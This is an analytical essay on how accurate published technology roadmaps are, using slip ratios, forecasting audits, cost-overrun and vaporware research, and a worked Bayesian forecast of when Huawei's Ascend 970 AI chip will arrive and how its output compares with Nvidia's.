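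These scores don't measure market success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if a tested system existed anywhere in the world. They recommend this rule because adoption depends on market conditions as well as technology. Under it, Intel's few 10-nanometre laptop chips would have counted as a success in 2017. The scoring also didn't penalise forecasters for technologies they had failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation.

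### Launches and volume

Volume production fell short of plans more often than first launches did. For Intel's 2021 plan, the median ratio is 1.0 using the company's declared dates and 1.2 using its volume dates. The ratio for TSMC's N3 is 1.0 using the company's own declaration and almost 1.3 using the first phone that contained it. SMIC's 14-nanometre chips brought in about 1 percent of its wafer sales in their first quarter. Huawei has shown an eighth of the full-size SuperPoD it promised for the end of 2026.

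This is partly because a factory can't reach volume before it makes its first chip, so if a roadmap has one date for both, its volume score can never be better than its launch score. A fair test would need separate volume promises, and most of the roadmaps have none. Some companies probably left them out deliberately, because it is much easier to show that a chip exists than to guarantee how many they can make.

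Volume did not lag in every case. xAI filled its Memphis cluster with chips months early, buying from a supplier that already made them in quantity. China quickly added capacity in older chips, which its factories already knew how to make. Volume lagged where yields were still low or a part such as HBM was scarce.

### Horizons of ten years or more

Eight milestones from the cases looked at least ten years ahead.

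| Milestone | Published | Horizon | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation prototype | 1981 | 10.4 years | 1.02 |
| 0.12 µm chips | 1992 | 12 years | 0.75 or 0.83 |
| 0.10 µm chips | 1992 | 15 years | 0.80 |
| 450 mm wafers in volume | 2001 | 12 years | At least 2.1 |
| 28.8 GHz processors | 2001 | 15 years | At least 1.7 |
| 3 million Chinese electric cars a year | 2015 | 10 years | 0.6 |
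| Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | 2017 | 13 years | At most 0.63 |
| AI solves a famous maths problem | 2024 | 29 years | 0.06 |

The last row comes from a survey of researchers, and the others from roadmaps.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast horizon, a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. By Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 percent of longer ones. By this standard, three of the eight milestones above would be successes, two of them from the same 1992 table. Of the other five, three were reached too early and two were never reached.

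Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time needed as to underestimate it. Fye and colleagues had to interpret government documents more than other sources, but the forecasts in them were about as accurate. That suggests the national chip plans missed their targets more because of what officials tried to predict than because officials made the predictions.

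The 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's 76 percent don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A system that arrived in 2001 would fulfill a forecast that it would exist by 2020, but not a forecast that it would arrive in 2020. Long-range planners seem to be much better at predicting what will exist than when, which also fits the chip industry's early warnings about the need for EUV.

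Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for a large grantmaking foundation, doubts that anyone can learn much from these audits. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists seven obstacles. Forecasters write vaguely, for example, and seldom state how confident they are. He commissioned a follow-up from the team behind the 2013 audit and still found the results hard to learn from. His complaint about missing baselines applies to the chip roadmaps. Extrapolating Moore's law in 1992 would have predicted feature sizes about as well as the 200 experts did, because they had extrapolated it too.

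### Keeping the dates and staying behind

When a follower completes a step, the gap in years changes by the time it took minus the time the leader took. TSMC and SMIC each needed four years to get from 28 nanometres to the 16/14-nanometre generation, so SMIC stayed about four years behind even though it beat its deadline.

Other followers have also met their deadlines without catching up. ICOT finished its prototype almost exactly on schedule, while ordinary workstations overtook its processors. Huawei has kept to its chip schedule so far, but Nvidia's lead in performance per chip has grown. Mistral reached GPT-4's level months before its own deadline, but OpenAI had a better model by then.

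Intel, by contrast, was late to volume production on most of its 2021 plan but still gained on TSMC in some respects, partly because TSMC spread its own generations further apart. There is little sign that Intel gained on density. Intel 4 reached volume production about three years after TSMC's comparable 5-nanometre process, and 18A came about three years after TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, the closest to it in density. A follower's record of meeting its target dates therefore has little to do with whether it is catching up, and anyone forecasting the gap has to predict the leader's progress as well.

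### Three causes of error

A roadmap date can be wrong because the planner made an honest mistake, or because the planner published an earlier or later date than it privately expected. These causes should leave different evidence.

| Cause | Direction of errors | With experience | Where outsiders can check | Private forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest planning error | Both, unless planners share a blind spot | Errors shrink | No change | Same as the public one |
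| Strategic optimism | Late, or short of target | Errors persist | Errors shrink | Less favourable |
| Strategic pessimism | Early, or above target | Errors persist | Errors shrink | More favourable |

The chip industry's roadmaps look like honest error. They were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, and the forecasters overlooked the problem of heat, as did Intel's technology chief. China's chip projections started from a wrong baseline, which was also an honest mistake, but planners probably raised some other figures in the same plan for political reasons.

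An organization's private forecast would show whether it believed its own roadmap, but outsiders almost never see one. The closest example among these cases is the European Commission, which kept a 20 percent target in law while forecasting 11.7 percent. It published both numbers, so it was hardly deceiving anyone.

### What cost overruns can prove

The strongest statistical case that forecasts are deliberately misleading comes from public works. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared actual construction costs with the estimates available when officials decided to build, for 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects worth $90 billion. Promoters object that later estimates are more accurate, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that only the early ones could have informed the decision. The same reasoning favours scoring the American exascale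 programme from its 2010 date.

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects, and the average overrun across all of them was 28 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and that estimators would get better with practice, but they found no improvement in 70 years. They reject overconfidence for the same reason, since a whole profession would surely have noticed it by then. They are left with the explanation that promoters lower their estimates on purpose to get projects approved. They cite interviews in which American transit planners told the researcher Martin Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, though they don't call this final proof.

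Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found that costs overran by an average of 45 percent on rail projects and 20 percent on roads. They speculate that this is because American states receive most highway money by formula, so a highway department with a fixed budget wants accurate numbers, while a city that wants a railway has to compete for a grant.

Honest estimates can produce a similar result. Suppose ten cities each propose a railway that will cost 100 million dollars, and honest estimators guess 80 million for five of them and 120 million for the others. If the government funds the five with the lowest estimates, every railway it builds will overrun by 25 percent. Better training wouldn't remove the bias, because the selection happens after the estimates are made. Selection can't explain what the planners told Wachs, but it could account for a good part of the 28 percent.

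Roadmaps go through the same kind of selection. Legislators and investors tend to fund the plan with the attractive date, and journalists quote the boldest chief executive. A set of famous roadmaps would therefore lean towards optimism even if everyone who wrote one had been sincere. The evidence from public works also concerns costs rather than dates, and railways are much more familiar to build than EUV machines.

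### Announcing early to hold off rivals

Software companies have long announced products before they could ship them, and customers call the ones that don't arrive "vaporware". Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 percent shipped more than three months late. They concluded that some companies had made false announcements on purpose, to discourage competitors from developing similar products.

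Lateness alone can't show that an announcement was dishonest, since honest programmers are late too. Theorists have worked out when a false announcement would benefit a company. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* considers an established company that faces a possible rival when neither is sure the new product will sell. An early announcement can stimulate demand, but it also affects the rival's decision to enter the market, which gives the company a reason to make a false one.

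*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats announcements as cheap talk, meaning statements that a company spends nothing to make. In the model, customers can still learn from an announcement if the company has a reputation to protect. By that reasoning, roadmaps from companies that return to the same buyers every year, such as TSMC and now Huawei, should be more credible than a plan from a committee that publishes once and dissolves.

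Shareholders also punish delays. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that, for 101 companies that missed a launch deadline, announcing the delay cut market value by 5.25 percent on average. Intel lost about twice that percentage in one evening in 2020. A company that expects such a penalty can sensibly add slack to the date or define "launch" so loosely that it can't miss it.

Of the cases, Meta's Behemoth model comes closest to vaporware. Meta advertised the model's test results while still training it, and never released it. But Meta may have found that the finished model wasn't good enough, and no public evidence shows that it planned from the start not to release it.

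### Promises that companies expect to beat

The best evidence for deliberate understatement comes from the stock market. Analysts publish forecasts of each company's profit, managers hint at what to expect, and investors reward companies that beat the forecast. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that between the mid-1980s and 2001 analysts usually started out too optimistic and cut their forecasts as the earnings announcement approached. By the later 1990s, their final forecasts were typically slightly too low.

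The pattern was strongest where managers stood to profit from it. The chance that a company faced a forecast that was too low was 66 percent if its insiders went on to sell more shares than they bought, and 54 percent if they did not. Richardson and colleagues inferred the motive from who benefited, because they couldn't observe what managers intended or told the analysts.

Large American companies still usually beat analysts' profit forecasts. *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update* (Butters, 2026) reports that 84 percent of those that had published first-quarter results by early May 2026 had done so, compared with a five-year average of 78 percent. If the forecasts were unbiased, companies would beat them only about half the time. Managers' own forecasts also tend to be low. When American companies published a range for their coming profit between 1996 and 2010, the results tended to fall near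 the top of it, especially in the later years.

Managers can also adjust the reported profit, within limits, and some of those companies beat their forecasts that way. Technology companies can similarly decide what counts as success. Intel decided when its processes were "ready", and OpenAI decided what an AI research intern was. An organization that defines success itself doesn't need to set a cautious date in order to meet it.

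Forecasts are probably more biased where nobody can detect the bias. Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken studied American managers' profit forecasts over five years in the late 1990s and concluded, according to Knowledge at Wharton, that managers are more likely to skew forecasts when they think they won't be caught. They also found that investors are sceptical of forecasts above what analysts expect. The technology cases loosely fit the first finding. The exascale promises, which anyone could check against a public benchmark, were mostly missed by modest amounts. The Chinese government never defined the AI industry, and it reached its targets for the industry's size in about 60 percent of the allotted time.

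### When understatement is plausible

Sanctions give companies and governments a reason to appear less advanced than they are. China's supercomputing centres responded by keeping their fastest machines off the official list, which nearly doubles China's slip ratio when it is calculated from that list. Huawei published its dates because it needed customers, and its specifications give little support to the suggestion, relayed by Cooter, that it plays down its individual chips.

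Organisations probably respond to sanctions more often by publishing nothing than by understating their capabilities. A company that publishes a falsely low specification puts off customers and risks exposure once someone buys and tests the chip. A laboratory that sells nothing can choose not to publish. Forecasters should worry most about understatement in programmes with a single state customer, but those programmes usually publish no roadmap rather than a cautious one.

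Applicants for subsidies want to look far behind today but certain to catch up if they get the money. In 2013 the US Department of Energy warned that the country probably wouldn't be first to exascale computing without more funding. Chinese chip executives proposed raising self-sufficiency from under 20 percent to 80 percent by 2030. Early in 2026 Intel warned that its next process depended on winning customers. Such warnings are conditional, so nobody can check them once the money or the customers arrive. A forecaster can learn more from them about what the author wants than about when the goal will be met.

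Companies in these cases that give later dates than they expect to meet are most likely doing so out of a habit of setting targets they can beat, as they already do with quarterly profit forecasts. Intel's current chief executive openly describes under-promising as his style. But his production dates for the 14A process haven't come due, so his reputation for beating promises rests mainly on yields and output so far.

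### One early chip, three explanations

A data centre started up with the Ascend 950DT about six weeks before the deadline Huawei had set in September 2025. Huawei may have published a date it knew it could beat. Its engineers may instead have given an honest estimate with some allowance for problems, or they may have published their best guess and the work went well.

All three explanations would produce the same delivery. The first two differ only in what Huawei's managers privately expected and why they added the slack. Luck is easier to rule out, but doing so takes many deliveries. Suppose a company with padded dates beats them 78 percent of the time, the rate at which large American companies beat profit forecasts, and a company that publishes its best guess beats it half the time. One early delivery then multiplies the odds of padding by 0.78/0.5, or 1.56, which would move someone who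 began at even odds to 61 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take five early deliveries in a row, and Huawei's 2025 plan contained only four chips.

Other evidence about the 950DT is mixed. Nothing public confirms that Huawei met the August date it reportedly set in June. A company with months of hidden slack in its schedule should have met that date, so any deliberate understatement was probably small. But Huawei then brought the 960DT forward by nine months, saying development had gone better than expected. Any company would give that explanation, whether it had been lucky, planned cautiously or deliberately understated its progress.

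Huawei may also have met the early date partly by shipping chips with less memory than it announced. Epoch AI assumes that the first chips carry 96 gigabytes instead of 144, which a teardown could confirm within weeks. Finding out whether managers had padded the date would require the internal schedule from September 2025 or the delivery dates in Huawei's orders to its suppliers, and Huawei has good reason not to publish either.

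## How a forecaster should weight a published roadmap

Forecasters rarely see a company's internal schedule, but they can correct a published date for its author's usual error without knowing the cause. The correction takes five steps.

1. Classify the statement and work out who could punish the author for missing it. Xu's date for the Ascend 970 was a soft commitment to customers. Huawei's founder, Ren, has also said that more than 2,000 Chinese companies are working with him towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from a Washington think tank, urged readers to take such predictions seriously. But no customer can cancel an order if Ren is wrong, and his figure is a kind of market share, which planners in China and Europe have been worst at predicting.
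2. Score the author's earlier milestones, counting cancelled ones as late, and keep first launches separate from volume production.
3. Choose a reference class with the same kind of author, promise and horizon, before working out what answer it gives. For the 970, that means companies' dates for new chips and manufacturing processes up to four years ahead.
4. Adjust the date, specification and volume separately. Huawei has kept its chip dates so far but cut the planned power of its Atlas 960 SuperPoD by nearly three-quarters, so a single discount would be wrong for both.
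5. Project what the leader will have by then, and be just as sceptical of the leader's roadmap. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028 and that the chip may get as little as 192 gigabytes of memory instead of a terabyte.

### Combining the author's record with the reference class

A milestone that takes twice as long as promised and one that takes half as long are equally large errors in opposite directions. The natural logarithm of actual time divided by promised time is 0.69 for the first, −0.69 for the second, and 0 for a milestone that arrives exactly on time.

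Suppose that every author has a typical log slip ratio, and that across the reference class these typical values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. One author's milestones also scatter around that author's typical value, with variance $\tau^2$. If the author has $k$ past milestones with slip ratios $s_1$ to $s_k$, the best estimate of the author's typical log slip ratio is

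$$\mu' = \frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log s_i/\tau^2}{1/\sigma^2 + k/\tau^2}$$

This is a weighted average. The reference class has a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, so it counts for more when its members are similar. Each past milestone has a weight of $1/\tau^2$, so the record counts for more when the author is consistent. Raising $e$ to the power $\mu'$ turns the average back into a slip ratio.

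The variance for the next milestone is

$$v = \frac{1}{1/\sigma^2 + k/\tau^2} + \tau^2$$

The fraction is the remaining uncertainty about the author, which shrinks as the record grows. The final $\tau^2$ is the variation due to luck in a single project, which a longer record doesn't reduce.

These illustrative inputs come from the chipmakers' results. TSMC's typical ratio was about 1.0, and Intel's seven late volume dates since 2012 average about 1.5, so 1.2 is a reasonable midpoint, which makes $\mu$ 0.182. Setting $\sigma$ to 0.2 puts two-thirds of authors between 0.98 and 1.47. Intel's seven ratios have a scatter of 0.19, so $\tau$ is also 0.2. Two companies make a small reference class, and someone with more data should replace these numbers.

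The table shows what happens if every milestone in an author's record has a slip ratio of 0.9.

| Past milestones | Estimated slip ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.92 |

One early delivery moves the estimate halfway (on the log scale) and should move it no further, because a company that usually runs late is sometimes early. In this model, a company with a typical ratio of 1.2 still has a ratio of 0.9 or better about one time in 13.

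### A forecast for the Ascend 970

Xu promised the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028, and the last day of that quarter was 39.4 months after the speech. Huawei now says only "2028", as 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会：昇腾960芯片提前研发就绪，超节点将采用NPO技术*, reported, which has the same last day. Two earlier chips on the roadmap have scores, at most 1.0 for the 950PR and 0.90 for the 950DT. Their logarithms are 0 and −0.105, so

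$$\mu' = \frac{0.182/0.04 + (0 - 0.105)/0.04}{1/0.04 + 2/0.04} = 0.026$$

That is a slip ratio of 1.03, which puts the median arrival at the end of January 2029. The variance $v$ is 0.053, so the standard deviation is 0.23. An 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, which gives ratios from 0.76 to 1.38 and arrival dates from March 2028 to March 2030. Huawei has about a 46 percent chance of meeting its date. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance that it cancels or replaces the chip, this falls to 41 percent.

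The result depends on some debatable choices. The two 950 chips share a processor die, so they are hardly independent, and the 950DT's score is for a first cluster, not volume production. Counting them as one milestone with a ratio of 1.0 would give a median of April 2029. The choice of reference class matters more. If the typical company were as punctual as TSMC, the median would be November 2028. If it were like Intel before 2021, the median would be June 2029.

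For the quantity of computing power, the forecaster multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{usable H100-equivalents} = \text{units} \times \text{power per chip} \times \text{usable share}$$

| Input, first year of volume production | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 500,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Usable share | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Epoch AI expects Chinese high-bandwidth memory to be enough for about 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028, mostly 960s, each worth about one H100. The 970 will carry as much memory as the 960, so the same supply would be enough for about a million 970s.

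The middle estimate for power is the published specification. Huawei could miss it because the 970 needs far more silicon in each package. It could also beat it, as Shilov expects one version of the 960 to beat its published specification for four-bit speed.

A chip's usable share is its actual performance relative to an Nvidia chip, divided by its on-paper performance relative to the same chip. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations study, that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100. Its on-paper performance is about 80 percent of the H100's, so its usable share was about 0.75.

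Multiplying the three middle inputs gives 1.5 million usable H100-equivalents. The low inputs give 0.45 million and the high ones 4.5 million, but all three are unlikely to be low or high at once. If they vary independently, the forecaster can square each input's distance from its middle value on a log scale, add the squares and take the square root, which narrows the range to between 0.7 and 3.2 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so the 970's first-year output would be about 1 to 3 percent of that.

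The number of units produced accounts for around four-fifths of the spread in the forecast, so a forecaster learns more from studying memory supply than from refining the launch date. Even counts of past production are unreliable. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for Huawei alone, though some of those chips contained processor dies from TSMC.

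The last step is to compare the date range with the leader's timeline. Nvidia released the comparable B200 in late 2024, so the range implies a lag of about three and a quarter to five and a quarter years.

### The "even if they succeed" argument

Some analysts treat the roadmap as an upper bound instead of applying the slip ratio. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei delivers everything on its published roadmap, shows that Nvidia would still be far ahead, and concludes that Huawei won't catch up this decade. With this method, analysts don't need to estimate how late Huawei will be, since any delay only strengthens the conclusion.

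The argument holds only if the company does no better than its roadmap. That was a safe assumption for Intel's plans in the 2010s, but by the estimate above, Huawei has a 46 percent chance of beating its date for the 970, so that date is closer to a median than to a limit. A proper bound would be a date that Huawei has only about a 10 percent chance of beating, which here is March 2028, nine months before the deadline.

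A published roadmap can be too pessimistic, as Huawei's has since shown. In April 2026, slides by Huawei (2026) on the website of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre still put the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. That September, after Epoch AI's analysis had appeared, the company brought the 960DT forward by nine months, which roughly halves the 17.5-fold gap in chip speed that Epoch AI had projected for 2027. If the 960PR also arrives in the third quarter with 8 petaflops of four-bit speed, twice the original figure, the gap would fall to about 4.4-fold, a quarter of Epoch AI's projection.

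The claim that Huawei trails by three to four years is more robust. The next table uses the same model to show how early the 970 would have to be to overturn that claim.

| 970 arrives by | Slip ratio | Lag behind the B200 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028, as promised | 1.00 | 4 years | 46% |
| March 2028 | 0.77 | 3¼ years | 11% |
| December 2027 | 0.70 | 3 years | 5% |
| December 2026 | 0.39 | 2 years | Practically none |

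A nine-month improvement like the 960DT's would not change the conclusion, because Huawei would have to be a full year early for the lag to drop below three years.

Dates matter even less for total output, because memory limits it. If Huawei replaced every 960 it made in 2028 with a 970, a year ahead of schedule, the same memory would support twice the computing power, and Huawei's total would rise from about 1 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. To reach half of Nvidia's total, Huawei would need 50 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as the 960 has. At one doubling per generation, it would have to be five or six generations early. This estimate is generous to Huawei, because more powerful chips need more silicon and SMIC's capacity would become the limit.

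Epoch AI also calculates a better bound that depends much less on Huawei's dates. It assumes that by the end of 2030 China's memory makers will start 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia should make in 2028, so Huawei would still be far behind in 2030 even if Nvidia's output didn't grow in those two years.

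McGuire's study shows why the margin has to be that wide. For his "very aggressive" case, he assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Less than a year later, 800,000 was Epoch AI's central estimate. His conclusion still held because he had also tested a hundredfold increase. By his figures, four million chips in 2027 would give Huawei 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power, so 80 million would give it about 40 percent.

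### Selling Nvidia chips to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The chip, similar to the H100 but with faster memory, was far more powerful than any the United States had let Nvidia sell there under its export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump saw less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from a total ban to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei.

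The main evidence was a system already on sale, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the 910C chips. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* reports that officials also expected much higher production and thought Huawei could make millions of these chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware compared that estimate with reports that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000. Epoch AI now puts the 2026 figure for the 910C at 430,000. American officials had therefore gone from probably underestimating production in June to overestimating it at least fourfold in December.

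McGuire used Huawei's September roadmap to argue against the sale. He pointed out that Huawei's 2026 chips would be less powerful than the 910C and that the company planned nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Asia Times had read the same roadmap as a sign that China was becoming much less dependent on American technology.

Xu's speech supports both readings, because he was modest about single chips and boastful about systems. McGuire calculated that even with aggressive assumptions Huawei could build only about 600 of its 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 racks. Counting systems understates Huawei's output because SuperPoDs are much bigger, but Xu claimed only 6.7 times the computing power of one Nvidia system, so 600 SuperPoDs would equal about 4,000 Nvidia systems, a little over 1 percent of Nvidia's total. Xu could therefore be right about the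 SuperPoD and McGuire about China's supply.

McGuire's claim that Huawei couldn't beat the H200 for two years now looks less accurate. He assumed Huawei could not move faster than its roadmap, but the wait will be about 15 months if the 960DT arrives on its new date. His estimate of how much the sale would help China looks more accurate. He argued that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's later figures for Huawei, 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 1 million from Chinese memory in 2028, are well below what those H200s would provide. The benefit also depended on Beijing allowing the imports, which it had not publicly agreed to do when Transport Topics published *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

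Opponents of sales have also overstated the evidence. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says that Huawei's 750,000 newest chips have less than 1 percent of its American competitors' computing capacity. That figure leaves out the 910C and the 950DT, which by Epoch AI's count provide more than half of Huawei's computing power this year.

Supporters of chip sales to China make an argument that no roadmap can settle. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that McGuire disputed in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huang argued more broadly in written testimony to the Senate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the controls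 are backfiring, because Chinese developers used to build their software around Nvidia's chips. If that's right, selling chips could slow Huawei down even if it is years behind. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but the argument should still be judged on its merits, using evidence about customers' choices.

A forecast of Huawei's output covers only part of China's computing power, which also comes from smuggled chips, legally imported chips and those of other Chinese designers. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, senators pressed Huang mainly about Nvidia chips smuggled into China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

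### Checks that don't depend on the author

Teardowns are the best check on specifications. TechInsights' *2026 Market Outlook Reports* describes one that confirmed SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor on N+3, the process Epoch AI expects the 950 and 960 to use. A teardown of the 970 would show how many dies it contains and who made its memory. But a teardown is possible only after the chip goes on sale, and examining one chip doesn't show how many others exist.

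Equipment orders give earlier warning because factories buy machines before they can make anything with them. Orders at Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, are therefore evidence about Huawei's plan to stack logic in its 2030 AI chip. Besi's orders hit a record €250 million in the last quarter of 2025, more than double the year before, and its unit orders for the relevant machines more than doubled again in early 2026. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. The order totals cover customers everywhere, and China's imports could fall while its capacity grows, because the Chinese toolmaker Naura launched its own bonding machine in March 2026.

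For the 970, the thing to watch is memory supply. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would become Huawei's bottleneck in 2026, and it expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Memory for a 970 that ships in December 2028 therefore has to enter production by about July, and a shortfall that summer would be a reason to lower the volume forecast before Huawei announced anything.

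Epoch AI puts Chinese memory two generations behind, while the consultancy Futurum, in *Escape Velocity*, puts it one behind and expects CXMT to move to the next generation, HBM4, in 2027. If Futurum is right, Huawei should have little trouble reaching the 970's promised bandwidth, though it could still be short of memory stacks.

Customers' orders are another way to check volume. Huawei's own count of supernodes works out at roughly three per customer, but a named buyer is better evidence. *Huawei* (2026), on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, links to a report that DeepSeek had bought 160,000 Huawei AI chips. That would be about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total for the year, so confirmation from DeepSeek or its data-centre partners would be useful.

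Benchmark rankings test the usable share, but they also depend heavily on software. SemiAnalysis ran two software packages on the same kind of Nvidia rack at about the same response speed, and one produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip while the other produced 9,228. A poor result for an Ascend chip could therefore come from immature software and improve within months. Rankings of finished models avoid part of this problem. The most informative result would be a high ranking for a model that a Chinese company had trained entirely on Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train R2 that way but couldn't.
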